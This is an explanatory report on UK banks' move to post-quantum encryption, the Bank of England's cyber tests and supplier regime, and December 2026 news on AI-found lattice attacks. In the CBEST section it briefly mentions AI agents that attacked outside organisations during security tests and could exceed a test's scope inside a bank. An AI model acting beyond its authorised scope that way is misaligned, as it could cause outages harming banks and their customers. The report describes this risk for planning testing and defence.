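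The FPC has good reason to want more than the national timetable. In the Global Risk Institute's survey, experts on average put the chance of a capable quantum computer within 10 years at 28 to 49%, and those 10 years end at about the same time as the timetable. A small insurer might accept that risk for its last few systems, but it would be much harder to accept at a bank whose payment instructions half the industry relies on.

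None of these dates binds financial firms. The NCSC gives advice, and the FPC expressed a judgement without making a Recommendation or giving a Direction. Business Quarter found no revised statutory deadline either. But the operational resilience rules do bind firms, and a bank that can't tell real payment instructions from forged ones would struggle to stay within its impact tolerances. Supervisors might therefore challenge a bank that has no plan in 2029, even if it has missed no legal deadline.

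### How the new methods work

The main replacements are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for both in 2024. Both rely on equations that would be easy to solve if they didn't contain small random errors.

Suppose a bank picks a public number, 37, and a small secret number, 3. It multiplies them, adds an error of 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 11. It publishes 37 and 11. A phone that wants to send the bank one secret bit picks its own small number, 2, and calculates two values:

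- 37 × 2, plus an error of 1, is 75.
- 11 × 2, minus an error of 1, is 21. To send a 0, the phone leaves this as it is. To send a 1, it adds 50, about half of 101, and gets 71.

The phone sends 75 and 71. The bank multiplies 75 by its secret 3, subtracts the result from 71 and finds the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 48. That is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If the phone had sent 75 and 21, the bank would have got 99, which is 2 short of 101, so the bit would have been 0. The errors are too small to change the bank's answer, but they make it harder for anyone to work backwards from the public numbers.

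With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could try every possible secret. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three standard versions, uses 768 secret numbers in a large set of equations and transfers 256 bits. No known method solves equations of that size in a reasonable time, even on a quantum computer. Cryptographers call this family of methods lattice cryptography.

In ML-DSA, the signer uses a similar secret to answer a mathematical challenge that depends on the message. It adds random numbers to hide the secret, and if an answer might still reveal something about it, the signer throws that answer away and tries again. The number of attempts varies, with an average of four or five, so some signatures take longer to make than others.

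### Why size matters

The new methods are fast, but their keys and signatures are much larger.

| Method | Job | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve P-256 | Key agreement | 64 | 64 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| Elliptic curve P-256 | Signature | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Signature | 256 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 |

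A customer opening a banking app won't notice an extra two kilobytes. Payment cards are more of a problem because they usually exchange data with the terminal in blocks of up to 256 bytes. An RSA-2048 signature fits into one block, while an ML-DSA-65 signature needs 13. Cards also have very little memory, and any delay keeps the customer waiting at the till.

Banks keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that sign and decrypt data without letting the keys out. Manufacturers designed the older modules for much smaller keys. An ML-DSA-65 private key is 4,032 bytes, although a module can store a 32-byte seed and recompute the key when needed. Some modules will need only new software, but banks may have to replace others.

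For payment messages, the format's limit on signature size matters more than the total amount of data. If a bank that signs ten million payments a day switched to ML-DSA, its daily signatures would grow from 0.64 gigabytes to 33 gigabytes, which it can store cheaply. But if the message format allows only 512 bytes for a signature, an ML-DSA signature won't fit, and every institution that uses the format has to change its software.

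### A bank's migration, step by step

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026), which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, published a roadmap in January that divides the migration into six phases. They run from making executives aware of the risk to checking continuously that the new encryption works. The group expects some phases to overlap, but a bank can't do much until it knows what encryption it uses.

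It therefore starts by listing every place where it uses RSA or elliptic curves. It can search its own code, scan its network, collect its certificates and ask its suppliers. Each method misses something. A network scan in June won't find a program that runs only at the end of the year, and a code search won't find encryption inside a product that the bank bought. The list of software components that the authorities want banks to keep for patching is a useful starting point.

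The bank then ranks its systems by how easily outsiders can reach them or copy their traffic, how long the data must stay secret, and how much harm a forged signature could do. An app that sends mortgage applications over the internet ranks near the top. So do the keys that sign software updates, because some devices that rely on them will be in use for a decade or more. A cable between two machines in a locked room, carrying exchange rates that will be public in a minute, ranks near the bottom.

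The bank may still want to convert a few unimportant systems first. The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggests using them as pilots, so that staff's early mistakes do little harm.

Firms next have to work with their suppliers, because a bank can't change the encryption inside a product it doesn't control. The G7 group notes that firms may struggle to get detailed plans from suppliers of cloud and cryptographic services. A large bank can insist on a date in its next contract, but a small building society may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. Some of the new encryption will arrive in ordinary updates. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft aim to complete their migrations by 2029, and that Apple, AWS, IBM and Meta have begun putting the new methods into their products.

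Informa Connect, an events company, describes the plan of an unnamed large European bank. The bank is assessing suppliers in 2026, will plan and prepare software in 2027 and 2028, and will move its critical systems between 2029 and 2031. That schedule would meet the NCSC's dates but leave no spare time, so a firm that the FPC wants to be ahead of those dates would need a faster one.

Before changing a live system, the bank tests the new method on old phones, over slow connections and with the other institutions it deals with. It can then switch a small share of its traffic and watch for failures before moving the rest.

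### Running old and new methods together

During the transition, a bank can protect a session with a hybrid approach. The phone and the server agree on one secret using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM, then combine them into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to read the session. Coker reported that NIST allows hybrids for particularly sensitive systems, but that they need more computing power.

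A hybrid also protects the bank if the new method turns out to be weak. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method that NIST was still considering as a standard, in about an hour. A bank that had combined SIKE with elliptic curves would still have been as safe as with elliptic curves alone.

Requiring both methods is safer than accepting either one. Suppose a server accepts ML-KEM but also accepts elliptic curves alone, so that older phones can connect. An attacker who controls the connection could attempt a downgrade attack, deleting a newer phone's offer to use ML-KEM so that the server uses elliptic curves alone. Modern protocols can detect the deletion, but the check often relies on an older type of signature, which an attacker with a fast enough quantum computer could forge.

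The last step is therefore to switch off the old methods. Signatures in particular gain little protection before then, because a forger can use the old method as long as the bank accepts it. The bank also has to protect its archives, for example by re-encrypting stored files and adding new signatures to loan agreements that must remain valid for decades.

### Preparing for the next replacement

The G7 Cyber Expert Group quotes NIST's warning that "this transition will certainly not be the last one required". The group and OSFI, the Canadian banking supervisor, therefore recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an encryption method without redesigning the systems that use it. OSFI's *Quantum Readiness Phases and Timelines* builds on a 2024 bulletin that already covered agility, inventories and talks with suppliers.

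Suppose a bank has 300 programs that each contain their own RSA code, and changing each one takes an engineer three weeks. Replacing RSA would take 900 weeks of work, and replacing its successor would take another 900. If the programs instead send encryption requests to a central service that chooses the method, the bank can later switch methods by changing the service once and testing the programs. The first migration may take longer this way, because engineers have to build the service and connect every program to it.

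A central service creates risks of its own. If it fails, all 300 programs may stop. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account may also be able to switch every program back to an old encryption method. The service therefore needs a backup and a list of old methods that nobody can turn on again.

### Why firms need to move together

A bank can sign messages with a new method only if the receiving bank can check the signature. Suppose 20 banks all exchange messages directly, through 190 connections. If 15 of the banks (75%) are ready, only 105 connections (55%) can use the new method, and the rest are still vulnerable. The other five banks may all be late for the same reason if they buy their software from the same supplier.

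The system can't safely switch off the old method until the last bank is ready. If each of the 20 banks has a 90% chance of being ready by a given date, and their delays are independent, the chance that all are ready is only 12%. Someone has to decide whether to wait, disconnect the late banks or let them send messages through another bank.

Industry groups have been trying to agree on dates and methods. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, produced the position paper *The Timeline for Post Quantum Cryptographic Migration* (2025) jointly with Canadian and European groups. In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group has published guidance on how firms can start adopting post-quantum cryptography, according to Financial Institutions News' *New guidance on quantum-safe cryptographic practices*.

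### How migrations go wrong

An incomplete inventory of vulnerable encryption can cause problems years later. Suppose a bank uses such encryption in 2,000 places and finds 98% of them. When it switches off the old methods, systems in some of the 40 places it missed may fail without warning. If it leaves the old methods on to avoid such failures, attackers can use them too. A bank can reduce the problem by first switching the old methods off for an hour on a quiet night to see what fails.

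The larger keys can also cause outages in equipment that has nothing to do with encryption. Internet traffic usually travels in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. A phone's opening message to a server may need two packets if it contains an ML-KEM key, and some older network devices drop the connection when that happens. The bank would see customers failing to log in, and the cause might be a firewall that nobody had included in the migration plan.

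Mistakes in the new software are another danger. Programmers have had decades to find the faults in common RSA programs, but only a few years to find those in ML-KEM programs. A program can follow the standard and still leak its key, for example by taking slightly longer to process some secrets than others. The FPC wrote in November that attackers might use frontier AI to exploit cryptographic vulnerabilities. A quick migration to badly written software could therefore make a bank less safe against attackers without a quantum computer.

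### Deadlines in other countries

The FPC noted in November that countries were beginning to diverge on timelines, implementation and technology. For example, the French and German cyber security agencies have recommended hybrids, while the US National Security Agency has not required them. A bank that operates in several countries might have to support more than one approach.

| Authority | Whom it addresses | Dates | Does it bind banks? |
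|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | UK organisations | Plan by end of 2028, priorities by end of 2031, the rest by end of 2035 | No |
| FPC | UK financial firms with the greatest systemic impact | Ahead of the NCSC's dates | No |
| US president | Federal agencies' most important systems | Key agreement by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | No, only agencies |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Financial sector in G7 countries | For example, critical systems in 2030–32; overall target of 2035 | No |
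| FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator | Swiss financial institutions | Roadmap by mid-2027 | Supervisory guidance |

President Trump set the US dates in an executive order in June 2026. For the most important systems, the US deadline is a year earlier than the NCSC's for key agreement and the same for signatures. It makes sense to change key agreement first because attackers may already be copying encrypted data to decrypt later.

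The order could still help British banks, because suppliers that want to keep selling to the US government have to offer products with the new methods and can sell the same products to banks. NIST wrote that the dates "leave little margin", so suppliers may be very busy around 2030, and banks that order late may have to wait.

The G7's dates are the most flexible. The Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair the group, but its roadmap is not formal regulatory guidance, according to the law firm CMS's *Quantum Computing in Financial Services*. The group called 2035 "challenging but prudent" and said firms could adjust the dates to their own circumstances.

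The Swiss regulator, FINMA, asks for less but sets an earlier deadline. It expects institutions to have a roadmap by mid-2027, about 18 months before the NCSC's planning date, according to Deloitte's *Post quantum readiness for Swiss financial institutions*. This seems sensible for a financial regulator, because a plan costs little compared with a migration and supervisors can use it to see which firms haven't understood the problem.

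### How far firms have got

Deloitte reported that only 8% of Swiss financial institutions have such a roadmap. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, so it has an interest in showing that firms are behind. But even if the true figure were three times as high, about three-quarters of institutions would have no roadmap.

Some large banks are further along. The credit rating company Moody's found that JPMorgan and HSBC were already testing post-quantum cryptography and systems designed for cryptographic agility, according to The Quantum Insider's *Moody’s Report Warns Quantum Threat Could Reshape Digital Finance Risk* (2026). Tests at two of the world's largest banks are weak evidence of progress at the average lender, and a bank can test a new method long before it changes its payment systems.

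The FPC's record doesn't include a figure for UK firms' progress, so it is hard to judge how demanding the NCSC's 2028 date is for them. A firm may also be further along than its plans suggest, because some websites and browsers already use hybrid key agreement, and an update may have added the new methods without the firm requesting them.

### The case against rushing

The best argument for going slowly is that banks need the same people for more urgent work. An engineer who spends a month replacing RSA in an internal system can't spend that month fixing flaws that attackers might use AI to exploit now. The FPC acknowledged that AI defence, the move to new encryption and better recovery plans would compete for technology skills and managers' attention. If no quantum computer can break RSA before the late 2030s, a bank that neglected patching to migrate by 2029 would have made the wrong choice.

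Products should also improve with time. A bank that moves later can learn from others' mistakes, and may get the new encryption as part of a routine upgrade instead of paying for a separate project. The G7 Cyber Expert Group says the transition "must be undertaken with care to be done safely" and would let firms take longer over lower-risk systems.

These are good reasons to take time over the main ledger or the card network, but they don't justify delaying the inventory. They also don't apply to steps that improve security whether or not anybody ever builds a large quantum computer, such as using hybrid encryption on public websites and removing encryption that is already weak. A report on priorities for the financial sector calls these "no-regret" steps, according to 1001rss' *Report Outlines Practical Approach to Prioritising Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in Financial Services*.

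Waiting for a different technology would be a mistake for most firms. Banks could send keys over quantum communication links, or share secret keys in advance and avoid public-key methods. These approaches may help in particular cases but involve trade-offs in cost, complexity and scalability, according to *G7 Key Considerations for Financial Sector Participants* (2026). For example, a bank might run a quantum link between two of its data centres, but not to every customer's phone.

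Starting early also makes it easier to be careful later. A bank that finishes its inventory in 2027 has four years to test and replace its priority systems before the end of 2031, while one that finishes in 2030 has only a year and will probably have to miss that date or shorten the tests.

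## How will the authorities test and coordinate the sector's defences?

The UK authorities test cyber defences mainly by having professional hackers attack a single firm's real systems and by asking many firms how they would handle the same imaginary disaster. In November 2026 the Bank of England said it would adapt both kinds of test to more capable attackers. It is also bringing senior people from the industry together in a new council, because there are some weaknesses that no firm can fix alone.

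### Attacking a bank with permission

CBEST is the Bank's programme for testing individual firms' cyber defences. Testers study which criminals or governments might want to attack a firm and how they work, then imitate their attacks on the firm's live systems. Few of the firm's staff know about the test, so it also shows whether the security team notices an intruder. The Bank and the FCA publish common findings, with input from the NCSC, so that other firms can learn from them (Oakes, 2025).

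CBEST comes closer to a real attack than any other test, but although it can find ways into a bank's systems, it cannot prove that none remain. Suppose a bank has ten exploitable weaknesses and the testers have an independent 50% chance of finding each. On average they will find five, and the chance that they miss at least one is 99.9%.

The results also go out of date. If a bank is tested every three years, and AI models keep improving at the recent rate METR measured, the length of the software tasks they can complete will double nine times between tests. Business Quarter reported that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. In July, according to UK Finance, the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme that firms run with less involvement from regulators.

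To imitate attackers who use AI agents, testers will probably need agents of their own. Using them on live systems is risky, because agents have already attacked outside organisations during security tests elsewhere. An agent that went beyond the scope of a test inside a bank could cause an outage. A person could approve each dangerous step, but the test would then be slower than a real attack and might make the bank's response look better than it is.

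### Stress tests on paper

The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) examines what an incident would do to the financial system. The Bank gives firms a scenario, usually a cyberattack, in which their defences have already failed. The firms then report how they would respond, without touching a live system. Oakes explained in May 2026 that this keeps attention on recovery rather than what went wrong.

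Taking part is voluntary. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains that the Bank will invite all systemic firms in rotation and ask organisations it doesn't regulate to join as observers and advisers.

The 2022 test, in which corrupt data disrupted a retail payments scheme, involved the scheme's providers and users. Firms had tended to focus on finding another way to send a payment, but the test showed that they could also reduce the harm of a missing payment, for example by giving a customer credit to buy food until her wages arrive. It also showed that firms needed to test their backup plans together with the payment infrastructure they use.

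In 2024 the Bank turned to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. In the scenario, firms lost their connection to the system that settles trades in government debt. A bank that can process only a tenth of its payments might want to send a margin payment to a clearing house before thousands of ordinary transfers. Firms found they weren't sure whether the FCA's principle of treating customers fairly allowed this, and the FCA confirmed that it did.

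The same test led the industry to write guidance on disconnecting from an infected firm. The Bank of England stressed that firms should understand what kind of disconnection they need, so they can keep some links to the payment and settlement systems. For example, a bank might block a partner's emails and files but still accept its payment instructions after extra checks. This could matter more as AI makes precautionary shutdowns more common.

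The main weakness of a paper test is that firms may promise things they can't all do at once. Suppose ten banks each report that they can restore a system in 24 hours with help from 20 of a supplier's engineers. If the supplier has 60 engineers, it can help only three banks at a time, and the last bank's system will take four days to restore. A paper test can catch this only if the Bank asks every firm what outside help it is relying on and adds up the answers.

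The results are also hard to grade. When the Bank tests whether banks could survive a recession, it can compare their remaining capital with a minimum. Oakes pointed out that operational risk has no such common measures. And because firms can decline to take part, those with the most serious weaknesses may be missing from the results.

### Rehearsals for the whole sector

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a partnership between the industry and the authorities, brings together about 40 of the most important firms and financial market infrastructures for SIMEX, the sector simulation exercise. Participants work through an unfolding crisis with the authorities.

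The 2024 exercise simulated a major infrastructure failure that forced the whole financial sector to shut down and restart. A power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 made that scenario look more plausible. The October 2026 exercise simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. The 2026 CORST, which the Bank launched in April, uses the same scenario. This lets the authorities compare how people acted in the simulation with firms' more detailed estimates of the damage.

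| Exercise | Scenario | Participants | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber stress test, 2022 | Corrupt data in a retail payments scheme | The scheme's providers and users | Published March 2023 |
| SIMEX, 2024 | Infrastructure failure shuts down the sector | Major firms and authorities | Lessons on the sector's readiness to restart |
| Cyber stress test, 2024 | Lost connection to the settlement system for government debt | Providers and users of wholesale services | Published July 2025 |
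| SIMEX, October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Major firms and authorities | Report for the industry to follow |
| CORST, 2026 | Same as SIMEX 2026 | Volunteers among systemic firms | Due in summer 2027 |
| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Several frontier AI incidents at once | Financial authorities | Not yet held when announced |
| CORST, 2027 | Includes frontier AI | Volunteers among systemic firms | Probably in 2028, if the Bank takes as long as before |

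SIMEX also lets firms practise using the arrangements they would rely on in a real crisis. Through CMORG's Sector Response Framework, firms warn one another and agree what to do. CMORG also has a Reconnection Framework for reconnecting a firm once it has recovered. Oakes said that timely warning through the Sector Response Framework could determine whether an incident stayed isolated or destabilised the system.

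These simulations don't involve real depositors, so the organisers have to guess how many would move their money and how quickly. If they underestimate either, the exercise will make the banks' plans look better than they are.

The exercise planned for December 2026 is for the financial authorities themselves. Business Quarter reported that the exercise would examine how they coordinate when several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once. The authorities already have an Authorities Response Framework for major incidents, but simultaneous attacks would strain it. The NCSC reported more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, about four a week, up from 89 in 2024. If attackers hit a payment system, a hospital and a telecoms company on the same day, someone would have to decide which of them the government's experts should help first.

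### The AI scenario in 2027

The Bank of England hasn't published the details of the frontier AI scenario, but it wrote in the July report that testing would probably have to focus more on disruption at several firms at once, failures that spread through technology suppliers, and having less time to react. A demanding scenario might have attackers use one flaw against six banks in a morning, while a rushed fix causes an outage at a seventh and a shared supplier switches off its service as a precaution.

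Earlier tests were two years apart, so a test in 2027 would come a year sooner than usual. Even so, AI may outpace the test. If the findings come out in 2028, open-weight models will probably have matched the best closed models that existed when the Bank wrote the scenario.

This is less of a problem for CORST than it would be for CBEST. CORST assumes that the attackers are already inside, so the Bank doesn't have to predict exactly what their models can do. If a bank learns that it needs six days to rebuild its ledger, that is useful whichever model the attackers used. But the test can't show how likely the attack is, or whether better defences would have stopped it.

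The Bank is also looking at AI risks that don't involve hackers. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering a test of AI's wider effect on finance. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* describes simulations of sell-offs that trading agents could cause. A bank could do well in the cyber test and still lose heavily in such a sell-off.

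### Sharing lessons and coordinating decisions

In July 2026 the Bank launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. Its members are financial institutions with access to advanced AI models, the financial regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. They share information about new threats and using AI for defence. For instance, if one bank finds that a model reports hundreds of flaws that aren't real, it can save the others weeks of work by warning them.

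Membership depends on having access to the models, so the forum may leave out the small firms that most need advice. Those firms can learn some of the lessons from the forum's published articles, such as the Bank of England's guide to harness engineering. The articles can't include everything, because details of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. A bank may also hesitate to describe its weaknesses in front of its supervisors.

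In the November report, the Bank outlined plans for a Systemic Resilience Council, which Business Quarter describes as a group of senior industry representatives who will coordinate responses to risks across the financial system. Firms face several expensive technology projects at once, including AI, new encryption, keeping vital services running in a severe disruption, and tokenisation (recording assets as digital tokens). People senior enough to set budgets can agree which of these to do first.

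The council's published role is to coordinate, and the Bank can't give it legal power over firms without an act of Parliament. The council's influence will therefore depend on what its members can commit their own firms to do, and on the Bank's separate powers as a supervisor. That may be enough where firms mainly need to know that others will act too, as when adopting new encryption for payment messages.

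The council will probably work less well when firms' interests conflict. Large banks might agree on a date that suits them and leave smaller lenders to catch up. The council also can't make a cloud or software company act unless the company's customers threaten to leave or someone else has power over it.

### Supervising the suppliers directly

The critical third parties regime is meant to supply that power. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must first consult the regulators and give the supplier a chance to object.

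A designated supplier has to manage the risks to the services that financial firms use, map the people and technology behind them, test whether it can keep the services running, and report serious incidents to the regulators and its customers. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can demand information, investigate and give the supplier orders. Their strongest sanction is to ban it from serving financial firms, but they would find this hard to use against a cloud company on which half the banks depend, because the ban would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

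These powers have little effect until the Treasury designates a supplier. It had designated none by January 2026, more than a year after the rules took effect. Oakes said in May that she looked forward to "further progress on this soon", and in July the Bank of England still wrote about the importance of "operationalising" the regime. Business Quarter's accounts of the November measures don't mention any designations.

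AI developers can fall within the regime because the legal test concerns the effect of a failure, not the type of company. A developer whose model helps bank staff write emails would probably not meet that test. If most large banks used one company's model to find and fix flaws, and couldn't keep up with attackers without it, the case for designating that company would be much stronger. Some banks may use these models through a cloud company, in which case designating the cloud company would cover part of the risk.

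But the regime covers suppliers that banks depend on, so it gives regulators no power over a developer merely because criminals use its model to attack banks. It is especially poorly suited to open-weight models, since when a bank downloads one and runs it on its own computers, there may be no continuing service to supervise.

Many shared suppliers will also be too small for designation. The July report raised the question of what resilience the authorities should expect of them, and UK Finance concluded that critical status "is not the boundary of what matters". For now, banks have to demand that resilience in their contracts. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help with other weak points by strengthening the rules for essential services that banks need to operate, such as energy.

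### Attacks that cross borders

On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board published Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). One reason is that firms in many countries share suppliers. According to SC Media UK's *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure*, the letter suggested preparing for disruption at several institutions at once and for rebuilding critical systems on empty machines. Martin reported that Bailey addressed technology providers as well as financial institutions.

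Bailey returned to the subject in a lecture in Zurich in November, calling for model testing and incident reporting, both of which would give banks time. Tests of a new closed model can show what criminals may be able to do some months later, when open-weight models catch up. Incident reports help within hours. If a bank in Tokyo discovers an attack at 9am in winter, when it is midnight in London, British banks would have six hours to close the same flaw before CHAPS opens, but only if the Japanese bank reports it quickly and says which software the attackers used.

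Firms have reasons not to report cyber attacks early. An early report may be wrong, alarm customers or help other attackers, and the firm that files it gets little of the benefit. Countries would also need to agree on what firms must report and who may see it. The Financial Stability Board can't force them to agree, because its members decide for themselves whether to adopt its recommendations.

Joint exercises need less agreement. In October, G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, in which officials talk through an imaginary attack, according to Sellers (2026) in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. The UK is also about to take over the G20 presidency. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the government told Bailey that the FPC's leadership on AI risks would be valuable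 during the presidency. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, so the UK will have an unusually good chance to turn these proposals into common practice.

### Did Parliament get what it asked for?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, which it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and clearer guidance from the FCA on how its rules apply to AI. It also wanted major AI and cloud companies designated as critical third parties by the end of the year.

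The authorities have since done a lot about cyberattacks. The Bank told the committee that it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and the plans for December and 2027 follow from that work. Waiting also had an advantage, because a scenario written in January would have missed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which Oakes was calling a "step change in cyber capability" by May.

But the slow pace of testing still supports part of the committee's complaint. The first CORST with a frontier AI scenario will take place at least a year after the committee's report, and firms may not see the findings until two years after the report. The Bank could shorten the wait by publishing urgent lessons as soon as it has them. The cyber tests also don't address the kind of harm to consumers that worried the committee, such as an AI system wrongly refusing someone a loan.

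The authorities' response is weakest on suppliers. The Treasury could see that many banks relied on a few cloud companies without knowing what the next AI model could do. In 2023 Parliament gave it the power to designate those companies, and the FPC had been warning about such dependence for years. AI developers are a harder case, because the Treasury would have to judge how much banks depend on products that change every few months. It could have designated the largest cloud companies first and decided about the AI developers later.

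## Did AI discoveries about encryption change the advice a week later?

The discoveries made the advice more urgent but didn't change its direction or the UK's migration dates. In the first days of December 2026, British and American authorities told organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. The head of the PRA also told banks and insurers to have contingency plans in case encryption weakens.

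The news was confusing because it involved two separate sets of discoveries. Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind the new encryption methods, but nobody can carry it out in practice. AI companies had also privately told the US government about discoveries that affect encryption in use today, and officials haven't revealed the details.

### Monday: Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the new attack described in one of them. The other three support the security of some lattice methods, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Software has checked the proofs,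 so the open question is how far anyone can improve the attack.

The attack exploits a shortcut that makes ML-KEM efficient. ML-KEM-768 hides 768 secret numbers in 768 equations. If every equation had its own random coefficients, ML-KEM-768 would need 589,824 coefficients. Instead, it arranges the coefficients in nine blocks and builds each block from one list of 256 numbers, which it shifts by one place for each new equation, so it needs only 2,304 random numbers.

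Cryptographers call a lattice with this kind of pattern "structured". Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the pattern, but Anthropic's algorithm uses it.

The algorithm needs a quantum computer and runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, a term for how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For a problem of size *n*, a polynomial algorithm might take *n*³ steps and an exponential one 2ⁿ. A quasi-polynomial algorithm falls in between and might take *n* to the power of log *n* steps, where log *n* is the number of times you can halve *n* before reaching 1.

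| Size of the problem (*n*) | Steps, polynomial | Steps, quasi-polynomial | Steps, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹² | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁶ |
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Cryptographers prefer problems on which the attacker's work grows exponentially, because a slightly longer key then makes an attack much harder. If the work grows quasi-polynomially, longer blocks add much less security.

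### Why reviewers still trust ML-KEM and ML-DSA

The exponent in Anthropic's actual algorithm is far larger than the table might suggest, so an attacker could not use it to break ML-KEM, with its blocks of 256, in 2⁶⁴ steps. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, as a new panel of 21 experts.

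NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker would therefore do much better with the older attacks, even though those are also impractical. Halving the exponent from 1,000 to 500 would be an extraordinary advance in mathematics, but it would not make the new attack practical.

The way the standards scale also helps. The algorithm's advantage appears as the blocks get longer, but ML-KEM keeps their length at 256 and gets stronger by adding more blocks, which makes the new attack much harder. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who noted that the computation the attack needs grows exponentially with a measure of the number of blocks. He added that the effect on real encryption might depend heavily on whether somebody can remove that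 obstacle.

The NCSC concluded on 1 December that the work was a theoretical advance and not a practical threat to the standards. NIST had assessed the results by 3 December and wrote in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident. Anthropic agreed that there was no practical threat but said its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, though not necessarily ones that make the standards easier to break.

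### Tuesday: a call for contingency plans

On 1 December Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the PRA, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research. She urged banks and insurers to prepare contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). *UK Watchdog Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cryptography Risks* (Seers, 2026) also linked the warning to rapid advances in AI.

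Braddick's concern went beyond the November advice. The FPC had asked firms to plan an orderly move from old encryption methods to new ones, and a bank could do that without planning for a weakness in the new ones. When Braddick spoke, the published research was about the new methods, so migrating faster alone wouldn't have addressed her concern.

The NCSC kept its timetable that day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, stressed that organisations should put the necessary investment into their business plans.

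### Wednesday: a warning without details

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the instructions included listing public-key algorithms and deciding what to do with equipment that can't be updated.

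The NSA, the White House's cyber director and the US cyber security agency also said in a joint statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use, but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, calling the danger neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The NCSC confirmed that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

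Officials disclosed that the discoveries came from AI companies and affect some current systems. They did not disclose which systems are affected, how an attack would work, how much it would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also leaves open possibilities such as an attack that already works on a few targets, or one that will become practical in a year or two.

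The NCSC called for "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, aimed this mainly at organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology, which describes most large banks. He suggested adopting the NCSC's recommended settings for internet connections and asking cloud providers about their plans. He recommended a "measured approach" for most other users. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an Australian agency also called for faster migration. Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle did the same in a joint statement.

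### What the unpublished discoveries might be

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken, or much weaker than people believed. He reasons that a better quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without great progress in building quantum computers. The NSA mentioned no such progress, so he concludes that the attack works on ordinary computers. He thinks that RSA and a longer curve, P-384, might be safe enough for a short time.

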